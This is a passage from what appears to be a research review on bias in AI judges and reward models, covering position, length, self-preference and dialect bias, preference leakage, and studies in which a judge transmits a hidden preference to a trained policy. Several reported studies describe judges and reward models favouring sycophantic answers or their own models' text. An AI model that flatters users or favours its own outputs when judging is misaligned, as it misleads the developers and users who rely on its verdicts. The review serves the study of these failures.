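The two reward models in the last rows are almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but one is twice as sensitive to the added features. A developer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference in sensitivity.

The sensitivity rate also counts verdicts that would have flipped anyway. Random flips should be about equally common in both directions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 291 wrong verdicts became correct and 384 correct ones became wrong. For the Skywork model, the counts were 243 and 288, which a statistical test could not clearly distinguish from an even split (p = 0.056). Zhou and colleagues describe both models as highly susceptible to several biases, but the net effect across all biases is small.

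On the other hand, the recheck may have made the test too easy. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an AI judge, so it may have removed some pairs because the added length misled it. The position test is limited too, because it puts the better response first and then second, and so detects a bias toward the first position but not the second.

Rewriting a response to test for one bias usually changes more than the feature being tested. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of GPT-4 rewrites with added formatting or references, and warns that these can also rephrase or expand the answer. A judge that prefers such a rewrite may be responding to the extra explanation. The identity statements raise a similar problem. One reward model reversed 55 percent of its correct verdicts when the better response began with a statement about race, but any irrelevant opening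 arguably makes an answer about a parking fine worse. Repeating the test with an equally irrelevant sentence that mentions no identity would show how much of the effect comes from race.

### When people like the feature too

The main objection to these tests is that people like many of the same features the judge does. References let a reader check a claim, headings make a long answer easier to use, and a longer answer often contains more information. A judge that favours such answers as much as people do is labelling them correctly.

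Subtracting people's preference from the judge's on the same altered pairs gives the judge's excess preference. Suppose people choose the longer version in 60 percent of pairs and the judge chooses it in 75 percent. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, so the judge's excess preference for length is 0.69. If people also chose the longer version in 75 percent of pairs, the same verdicts from the judge would show no excess.

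In JudgeBiasBench, people labelled the original pairs, but a model checked the altered ones. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem for three of their seven biases by using questions with known answers. They had a model add invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to wrong answers, and make the correct ones plain or hesitant. These changes don't affect which answer is correct, so a judge that changes its verdict has made a mistake. They also checked 50 examples of each kind by hand. This design can't measure whether a judge gives formatting too much weight when both answers are correct, which is the more common situation in preference data.

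Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes, small classifiers that predict human labels from a judge's internal activations. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the judges' own verdicts matched human labels 45.6 percent of the time, while the probes reached 84.6 percent. Length could explain most of that accuracy, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9 percent on this benchmark. After the researchers statistically removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent with shuffled labels. This is a cautious estimate, since removing length also removes anything people legitimately value in longer or shorter answers.

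The activations therefore contain information about quality that is missing from the verdict. To find out where the biases enter, Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges while the judges were running. In a typical network, edits a little over halfway through changed the verdict, though the verdict became readable only near the end. Position and length bias ran through internal pathways that the researchers could locate and switch off. A method that needs less computation, which estimates each component's contribution without removing it, often identified the wrong components.

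Reading the activations requires access to the model's weights and some human labels to train the probe. It also helps little where surface features don't mislead the judge. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the probes gained about one percentage point over the raw verdicts.

### Judging its own text

A judge may favour answers that its own model wrote. The raw win rate it gives those answers can't establish this bias, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win, so the tester has to control for answer quality.

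Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing answers with similar scores. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had two other models score every answer from 0 to 10. They counted two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in such pairs. To remove the judge's general preferences for position and style, they subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that contained none of its answers. More capable models were often no less biased toward their own text, and some were more biased.

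The matching is approximate. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so some "equal" pairs must differ in quality. When three experts grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8 percent of pairs.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference by having models select text instead of writing it. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then rated the resulting sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets a higher average, with Kimi K2.6 rating its own 1.09 points higher, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points in a statistical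 model that allowed for the quality of each selector and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

In a second experiment, however, labels had a clear effect. Chae and colleagues told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. Who had actually chosen the sets made no significant difference.

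The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A judge may favour its own prose because the style is familiar, and Chae and colleagues had removed the prose. Preference data contain prose, so the equal-quality test is closer to the labelling task, even though its matching is imperfect. Given the experiment with labels, a developer can take the simple precaution of removing anything from the judge's prompt that identifies the source of a response.

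### Agreement, overall and by group

Overall agreement with human labels is easy to report, but it can hide a large bias on a small group of pairs. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs, 100 of them in dialect, and the judge agrees with people on 80 percent of the other pairs but only 30 percent of the dialect pairs. That makes 7,920 + 30 = 7,950 agreements, or 79.5 percent. A judge equally good on both groups would score 80 percent. The margin of error with 10,000 pairs is about 0.8 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two judges. Even if the first judge disagreed with people on every dialect pair, it would still score 79.2 percent.

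A developer therefore has to report accuracy on the dialect pairs separately and collect enough of them. Estimating an accuracy of 30 percent to within 5 points takes about 320 pairs. A random sample would need about 32,000 pairs to contain that many, so seeking out dialect pairs takes less work.

Measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each group can still miss a bias if its errors favor some groups and count against others. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a fine-tuned Gemma model to grade 12,100 English essays by speakers of 11 languages. The model put 77.8 percent of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as trained human raters did. Agreement barely varied by language, from 75.6 percent for Italian speakers to 79.8 percent for Turkish speakers. It was even slightly lower for German speakers (76.5 percent) than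 for Japanese speakers (79.1 percent).

Within the bands, however, the model agreed with the raters on 85.6 percent of high-band essays by German speakers but only 51.6 percent of those by Japanese speakers. In the medium band, it agreed on 63.6 percent of essays by German speakers and 91.9 percent of those by Japanese speakers. The model scored German speakers higher throughout, which produced errors in the medium band and correct grades in the high band. On a scale up to 5, speakers of the four European languages scored between 0.21 and 0.33 points more than speakers of the three East Asian languages in the same band.

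Gayed can't tell how much of this is bias. Each band covers a range of scores, and the public data don't include the raters' exact scores, so European-language speakers may have written better essays within each band. Or the model may have penalized surface features of East Asian speakers' English more than the raters did. Testing that would require essays that differ only in those features, or at least the raters' exact scores.

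### Dialect and other varieties

There is less direct evidence on dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a pairwise judge. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL), each with a version that crowdworkers had written in White Mainstream English (WME). Some papers call these varieties AAVE and SAE. Three models saw each tweet either alone or next to its counterpart, and rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and articulateness.

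Even when the models scored each tweet separately, they gave the WME versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. On articulateness, the average gap was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the gaps, which counts as a medium effect. Showing the tweets side by side widened the gap on most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52 percent. Some additional Llama models showed weaker side-by-side effects than the main Llama model. Naming the dialects in side-by-side prompts widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

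AI judges often label preference data by comparing responses side by side, so tests that show them one text at a time may underestimate their dialect bias. But the experiment measured stereotypes, not how models judge answer quality. A model could rate a tweet in African American Language (AAL) as less articulate and still choose an AAL answer that gives better legal advice.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American Language (AAL), and that differences in syntax triggered this preference most strongly. Three native speakers checked the paired texts. The study did not test whether the models rank answers as people would. *DialectLLM* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade how well models wrote regional varieties such as Philippine English, but calls AI judges "suboptimal"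 for the task. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were less accurate on AAL than on White Mainstream English.

None of these studies has a judge choose between two equally good answers that differ only in dialect. In a test of this kind using the landlord question, AAL speakers would first confirm that both versions give the same advice and read naturally. The judge would then see each pair in both orders, with the user's question in each dialect. With 400 pairs, the share of verdicts for WME would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 70 percent from 50.

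Most of the evidence on non-native English, including Gayed's offsets, comes from essay scoring. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native writers when the model correctly identified them as non-native. The effect varied between sets of essays and reversed in at least one.

Studies that compare whole languages don't show which dialect a judge will favour either, because their results conflict. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), most judges favoured the English answer when two answers were in different languages. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, explained only part of this preference. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gave four judges pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of verdicts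 differed from those on the English version, and the judges were most accurate in English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese answer more often.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found a third pattern when AI judges scored answers one at a time. Their scores for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale depending on its language, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Reward models gave English the lowest scores. That gap may mean little if the prompts also changed language, because reward scores for different prompts don't share a zero point.

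### Warnings and second passes

The simplest way to reduce a known bias is to name it in the judge's instructions. Yin and colleagues tested two versions of this on three models and seven biases, making 21 combinations. One version put a warning in the prompt. The other added a second pass in which the judge criticized its own verdict for a named bias and then decided again. The second pass improved every combination except position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0 to 78.2 percent. The warning improved 13 combinations, left one unchanged and made seven slightly worse, including formatting bias in all three models.

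The judges improved most where they had been weakest. Gemma chose the correct answer over a wrong one with invented citations 51.0 percent of the time. A warning raised this to 74.8 percent, and a second pass raised it to 65.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 78.8 percent to 90.6 percent with a warning and to 84.4 percent with a second pass. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 initial errors, while the second pass corrected 28. In a typical second-pass failure, the critique described the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still described the original verdict as unbiased.

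The second pass helps less when the developer doesn't know which bias to name. When Claude checked for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on padded answers rose from 94.0 to 94.8 percent, compared with 98.6 percent when the prompt named the bias. The general prompt did about as well as the specific one on position and emotional tone.

These gains may overstate the benefit for preference data. In the tests of citations, confidence and formatting, the feature was always added to the wrong answer. A judge that learned to distrust citations would score well on such a test but would mislabel good answers that cite real sources. After the debiasing training that Zhou and colleagues tested, one Qwen judge was right on 72.1 percent of the original pairs but 77.4 percent of the altered ones, where the worse response had the added feature. The judge may have been treating the feature as evidence of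 a bad answer. A fair test would also add the feature to better responses.

Prompting also reduces self-preference and dialect bias, but less reliably. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, before choosing, which reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate both dialects fairly. This reduced the gap between the dialects for many traits, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and between runs. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, editing the models' activations reduced dialect bias more than prompting did.

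In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far a judge's scores move when they reformat the responses, then shrink the scores toward a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that such a change will rarely move the final scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99 percent with the original rankings. The guarantee has limited value for preference labels. The noise averages to zero, so it leaves a constant bonus for standard English in place, and shrinking the scores reduces that bonus and the real differences in quality by the same proportion.

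## Training experiments: does the bias reach the reward model and the policy?

The derivation predicts that a reward model learns whatever preference its labels contain, and that a policy tuned on its scores learns the preference too. To check this, researchers train a model on labels from a known source and look for the source's preferences in the result. Most experiments cover only part of the path from labels to reward model to policy. Some stop at the reward model, some tune a policy with a finished reward model, and some use DPO to train the policy directly on the judge's labels. The results are easiest to interpret when only the source of the labels changes, but few experiments are designed that way.

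### From labels to the reward model

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for five features in the labels of Skywork v0.2, a public training dataset, and in the scores of four reward models trained on it. The features were length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

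For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions with more of the feature, then rewrite those versions to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, keeps side effects of rewriting from counting as bias. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer one in 60.1 percent. But people preferred lists about as much as the models did, so people and models disagreed on only about 15 percent of the structure pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

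To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used a list, that response was labelled the better one 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward model's. The researchers conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in the data.

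The jargon result may not require amplification. A preference of 54.4 percent corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18, but the test records only which version scored higher, so a reward model that copied this gap exactly would choose the jargon version in every pair where nothing else differed. The labels may not have been biased toward jargon either. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expert content, and raters who wanted the content would have chosen the jargon along with it. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to favor jargon even when the raters don't. People did like jargon less when the rewrites isolated it.

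Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human, so their experiment tests whether bias passes from labels to the reward model, but not how much bias an AI judge would add. They also tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same rewritten pairs. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Labels from these judges would probably have made the reward models more sycophantic.

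To reduce the bias, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on new counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, two features the models had not favoured more than people did. With 100 human-judged pairs per feature, changes of 3 to 5 points could be chance, but training data in which the feature always loses would be expected to produce such a rise. A developer who did the same for standard English, without first measuring how much people prefer it, could end up with a reward model biased toward dialect.

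*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests the step from an AI judge to a reward model more directly. Google's Gemma model compared responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to Gemma's labels that gives each rubric item its own coefficient, which shows how the item affects the reward. The coefficient for sycophancy was positive, so the reward model had learned to favor sycophancy from those labels despite the constitution's instruction.

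A visible coefficient is easy to correct, and the researchers suggest fixing its sign in advance. They also point out that a reward model is less able to learn a bias that depends on information missing from the rubric. Leaving dialect out of the rubric would therefore help, but an item such as "professional tone" could reintroduce the penalty on dialect.

A predictor trained on model-written answers can learn the wrong signs of a good answer, even without a judge's labels. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked models from four families to write answers aimed at four levels of user engagement. They trained a predictor on these answers and tested it on real ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. It picked the most popular of four answers 24 to 26 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The models had added claims and step-by-step reasoning to make answers more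 engaging, but real votes were more closely associated with emotional and expressive writing. Votes also depend on things other than quality, so this is weaker evidence about preference labels.

### From a teacher to a trained judge

A judge can also inherit biases. Developers often build a cheap judge by having a stronger model, the teacher, label pairs and explain each verdict, then fine-tuning a small open model on the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two datasets of GPT-4's judgments. For comparison, they trained a second set of judges on GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on the same pairs, so that only the teacher differed.

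GPT-4's students did better than GPT-3.5's on ordinary tests. On a sample of human-labelled Chatbot Arena pairs, GPT-4's students scored 58.3 and 58.5 percent, depending on the dataset, and GPT-3.5's scored 56.5 and 53.8 percent. The order reversed on a test in which GPT-4 had written the worse response in every pair after being told, for example, to go off topic or include errors. On that test, GPT-4's students chose the better response 18.2 and 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.9 and 31.4 percent for GPT-3.5's.

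GPT-3.5's students also chose GPT-4's flawed answers most of the time. The choice of teacher therefore explains a difference of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the remaining errors must have other causes, such as the small model's own bias toward fluent text.

Liu and colleagues then kept only the pairs that both teachers had labeled the same way, so that the students' training data differed only in the written explanations. The gap between the students shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points on one dataset and grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other, so the explanations alone were enough to pass on the bias. GPT-4's explanations in the training data had praised qualities typical of its own writing, such as depth and extensive citation. A reward model trained only on labels isn't exposed to bias from explanations, but a developer who trains a judge to explain its verdicts can't remove the bias just by discarding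 disputed labels. Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by having a second model filter the labels and rewrite the explanations, without a loss of accuracy on six standard benchmarks.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model inherits some of its biases from the language model it is built on, before any training on preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

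Different training data can't explain all of this. In earlier work by the same group, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data but had different base models. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models. When they trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, the difference persisted.

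The study used one-word answers, which are very different from answers to the landlord question, and it didn't examine dialect. Still, its results are a reason not to attribute every bias in a reward model to the judge. They also mean that a fair comparison of human and AI labels has to start both reward models from the same base model.

### From the reward model to the policy

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjusted two small trained reward models, GRM and FsfairX, and used them to tune policies. Each reward model scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on these pairs with DPO. They repeated this with the same responses after adjusting the scores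 in one of three ways, so any difference between the resulting policies came from the adjustment.

The simplest adjustment subtracts a fixed penalty per character from the reward model's score. The second uses local regression to estimate the effect of length from the scores, then removes it. The third, which Shinoda and colleagues propose, edits the reward model instead of its scores. They looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt, and replaced that activity with its median value, which affected less than 2 percent of the neurons.

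The table shows how much the average length of each policy's answers changed on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test questions. The changes are calculated from the lengths that Shinoda and colleagues report.

| Policy and reward model | Unadjusted scores | Length penalty | Local regression | Edited neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | +11% | −20% | +8% | +12% |
| Llama, FsfairX | +20% | −4% | −2% | +19% |
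| Gemma, GRM | +18% | −7% | +10% | +15% |
| Gemma, FsfairX | +28% | +7% | +1% | +28% |

The policies responded to changes in the reward. The length penalty cut FsfairX's effect on the length of Gemma's answers from 28 percent to 7 percent, and it made the other three policies' answers shorter than before tuning. Editing neurons hardly changed either the length of the policies' answers or FsfairX's length bias. When the better response was the shorter one, FsfairX picked it 77.9 percent of the time before the edit and 78.0 percent after. The length penalty raised this to 85.1 percent.

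The reward model GRM was about equally accurate when the better response was longer (89.9 percent) and when it was shorter (89.3 percent), which suggests little length bias. Yet policies tuned with it wrote longer answers, perhaps because the best of five responses is usually a little longer. A change in a policy after tuning therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is biased. To check for bias, a developer also needs to know which responses people would have chosen.

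AlpacaEval can't establish whether the shorter answers were better, because its judge is GPT-4 Turbo. With GRM's scores, the length penalty lowered Llama's raw win rate from 47.5 to 40.2 percent but raised its length-corrected win rate from 37.5 to 44.5 percent. Neuron editing raised both rates from the same baselines, to 50.1 and 41.9 percent. The editing may have removed some other unhelpful preference, or moved the policy toward a style that GPT-4 Turbo rates more highly.

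### From the judge to the policy, and back to the judge

The same problem arises whenever an AI model supplies the training data and a related model judges the resulting policy. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours a policy trained on data from a related model. They considered three relationships between the data source and the judge: both are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

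In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three source models then judged the resulting policies against each other on two public benchmarks.

The leakage score measures how much more often each judge prefers its own student than the two judges do on average, as a share of that average. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 62 percent win rate and Gemini gives that student 38 percent, with the reverse for Gemini's student. Each student's average is 50 percent, and its own judge exceeds that by 12 points, so the score is 12/50, or 24 percent. With Mistral students, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6 percent, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1 percent, so not every pair shows the effect.

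Li and colleagues varied the relationship and the training method for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between data source and judge | How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning on the source's answers | 23.6% |
| Source descends from the judge | Fine-tuning on the source's answers | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | Fine-tuning on the source's answers | 8.9% |
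| Same family, different series | Fine-tuning on the source's answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on the source's preference labels | 5.2% |
| Same model | Examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

The DPO result is the relevant one for preference data, because GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between paired responses from an existing dataset, after the students had learned from human-written examples. The judges still favoured their own students slightly. The score of 5.2 percent is equivalent to each judge giving its own student 52.6 percent of wins where the other judge gives it 47.4. Choosing between other models' texts passes on much less of a judge's preferences than supplying the text itself. The result comes from one pair of judges and one base model, and the two benchmarks gave rather different figures (7.7 and 2.7 percent).

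Style explains much of the favouritism. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4 percent of the time. When another model paraphrased the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. In a separate test that mixed the source's answers with human-written ones, leakage grew with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold below which the training data was safe.

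A developer can easily use one model both to label the preference pairs and to grade the tuned policy. If GPT-4o does both, its bias toward a certain style raises the grade. A switch to human labels could then look like a loss of quality even if people preferred the new policy. The developer therefore needs people, or at least an unrelated judge, to do the final test of whether human ratings have corrected the bias.

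### When the text carries no sign of the bias

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a judge can transmit a preference unrelated to the text it judges. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model wrote number sequences, and another copy of it, told to love a particular animal, chose between them. When that animal was the cat, the first copy's measured preference for cats was 5.5 points above a control after DPO on these choices, and 7.9 points below it after DPO on the reversed labels. The effect was weaker for pandas.

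The researchers in that experiment isolated the bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores before forming the pairs. An ordinary judge's scores depend mostly on things other than the bias, so Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables in groups of eight. A judge with a favourite animal, built from the same base model, scored the lists, and the training standardized the scores within each group. The comparison was a second run that differed only in the judge's favourite animal.

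The students moved toward their judge's animal in 17 of the 46 settings that passed a validity check. Removing only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed eliminated this transfer, so that part must have caused it. Each judge favoured syllable strings that shared letters with its animal's name, and either larger or smaller numbers.

The effects were tiny. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of naming one animal instead of the other by about 7 percent, and in four of the successful Llama settings the student's actual choices changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. They also found that judges that preferred undesirable answers, such as rude or harsh ones, could change the students' answers.

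Dialect is visible in the response, so dialect bias doesn't need such a hidden route. A judge that prefers standard English rewards it directly, whichever model family the policy comes from. These experiments are still relevant to dialect bias because they show that a consistent preference can reach a policy even when it accounts for only a small part of the judge's score, between 0.4 and 4 percent in Kim and Choi's settings.

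### When poor agreement did no harm

Two studies from 2024 seem to point the other way. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a small model, OPT-125M, on part of Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data and had it label the rest. Its labels matched the human ones on only 60.6 percent of pairs. The researchers then tuned two versions of each policy on the same pairs, one with the small model's labels and the other with the human labels. A large reward model scored the version tuned on the small model's labels as high as the other or higher, for policies of several sizes and families. GPT-4, comparing responses to 100 prompts, chose each version about equally often.

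The small model's errors seem to have been mostly on pairs where the two responses were close in quality. Where the small model disagreed with people, the large reward model agreed with the small model 44.3 percent of the time. GPT-4 also gave less consistent verdicts on those pairs when asked ten times. The derivation predicts that wrong labels on near-ties do little harm, as long as they don't all favor the same kind of response.

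Another of Tao and Li's results suggests their test wasn't very sensitive to the labels. Training on all the small model's labels raised a policy's average score by 2.61. Training only on the pairs where that model contradicted the human label still raised the score by 1.79, more than two-thirds as much. Much of the gain must have come from something other than agreeing with people, perhaps practice at writing dialogue, since both policies learned to imitate the winning responses before DPO. If the score changes so little when every label contradicts the human one, a bias on a few hundred dialect prompts would hardly affect it.

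The small model had also learned its preferences from human labels. If the crowdworkers marked down dialect, the model could have learned to do the same, and the two policies would match because they shared the bias. An AI judge that follows only a prompt has not learned from these raters' labels. In Tao and Li's test, GPT-4 working only from a prompt was in some cases a worse labeller than the small model.

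Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human and synthetic labels for simulated robots learning to stand, walk and run. Policies could perform similarly even when the labels disagreed, though human labels worked better early in training and synthetic labels worked better later. Policies with somewhat different rewards can end up with the same result in these tasks because success is a single outcome, such as walking well. Language has no such single outcome, so two policies can give a tenant equally sound advice about a deposit while one of them never uses the tenant's dialect.

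Both studies measured overall performance, mostly with older or non-language models. The 2026 animal experiments tested for one specific preference and found that it could transfer. These results are compatible, because an overall average can stay about the same when one feature changes.

### The missing twin experiment

To measure what an AI judge's dialect bias adds, researchers could have people and the judge label the same pairs, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models on counterfactual pairs in AAL and WME. The same design would work for sensitive content, with pairs that differ in, for example, how directly they discuss self-harm. A search of the published research found no such experiment on either subject.

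Several studies come close to testing whether human and AI labels for the same pairs produce reward models with different biases. Tao and Li used both kinds of labels on the same pairs, but compared the resulting policies on average quality. Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback on harmless dialogue, but did not check whether the reward models differed on particular kinds of content. Liu and colleagues looked for one specific bias in judges trained on two sets of labels for the same pairs, but both sets came from AI models.

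A twin experiment on an ordinary dataset might well miss the effect. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are in dialect, and 50 of those have one response in dialect and one in WME. If people choose the WME response in 50 percent of these pairs and the judge chooses it in 70 percent, the two sets of labels would contain about 25 and 35 choices for WME. That difference is only about two standard errors, before counting any randomness in training. With 1,000 such pairs, it would be about nine standard errors. Researchers would have to write or collect most of those pairs on purpose, and train each reward model several times to separate the effect of the labels from chance.

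## Audits of reward models on dialect

Without a twin experiment, the closest evidence on dialect comes from audits of finished reward models. An audit can show that a reward model scores one dialect lower than another, but it reveals much less about why. The preference could come from an AI judge, human raters, or the language model underlying the reward model.

### A benchmark in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. They started from RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. People chose the better response in some pairs. In others, the response from the stronger of two models counts as better. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove items containing code, which translation could break, and kept 1,843.

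They then translated the prompts and responses into AAL with two sets of ten rules. One set changes grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The other respells words to match AAL pronunciation, for example turning "with" into "wiff".

All 17 models chose the better response less often in AAL. Average accuracy fell from about 78 to 74 percent, which is roughly 73 extra errors per model. Individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 of the 17 were statistically significant.

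Some of the errors concerned safety. A DPO-trained model called Matter scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the iPhone question was in WME, but scored "1234" higher when the question and answers were in AAL.

According to the derivation, a fixed bonus for WME cancels when both responses are in the same dialect, so the drop in accuracy would mean that the models are worse at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL. But the iPhone example suggests another cause. The rules altered several words of the refusal but none of "1234", so a penalty on AAL would have applied only to the refusal. In four of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues list, the wrongly preferred response is a line or less and has at most one altered word. Eight chosen examples can't show how common this is. Measuring accuracy only on pairs in which the rules altered both responses to a similar degree would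 help separate the two causes.

### The preference for WME answers

To measure dialect preference more directly, Mire and colleagues compared the scores that the same answer received in WME and in AAL. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, which makes models that score on different scales comparable.

All 17 models scored WME answers higher than AAL answers, with d between 0.34 and 0.85 for AAL prompts and between 0.39 and 0.96 for WME prompts. The lead for WME was only slightly smaller with AAL prompts for 13 of the models, and no smaller for the other four, so the models showed little or no preference for answers in the user's own dialect. Tuning a policy on these scores would push it toward answering AAL speakers in WME.

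Another comparison on the same translated data gave larger effects, with d from 0.44 to 1.03. These values match neither of the tests that held the prompt fixed, so the prompts probably changed dialect along with the answers. If so, the gaps include the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to every score under a given prompt, a problem that the fixed-prompt tests avoid.

On human-written text, the preference for WME largely disappeared. This dataset had 2,365 pairs: the 2,019 tweets with WME rewrites that Kondapally and colleagues later used to test judges, and 346 texts from online sources and transcribed speech. Six reward models scored the WME versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no clear preference. One model, SOLAR, scored WME higher on the translated benchmark (d = 0.47) but AAL higher on the human-written texts (d = 0.65).

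The researchers also used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL. On the human-written data, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that more closely resembled AAL. But this analysis compares different texts, so differences in topic or tone could produce the correlation.

The human-written pairs had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt followed by a tweet or a line of speech. Reward models learn from answers to questions, so their scores for a stand-alone tweet may be a poor guide to how they would score an answer about a deposit. The translated data have the right format, but the language is less natural.

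### What translation rules do to an answer

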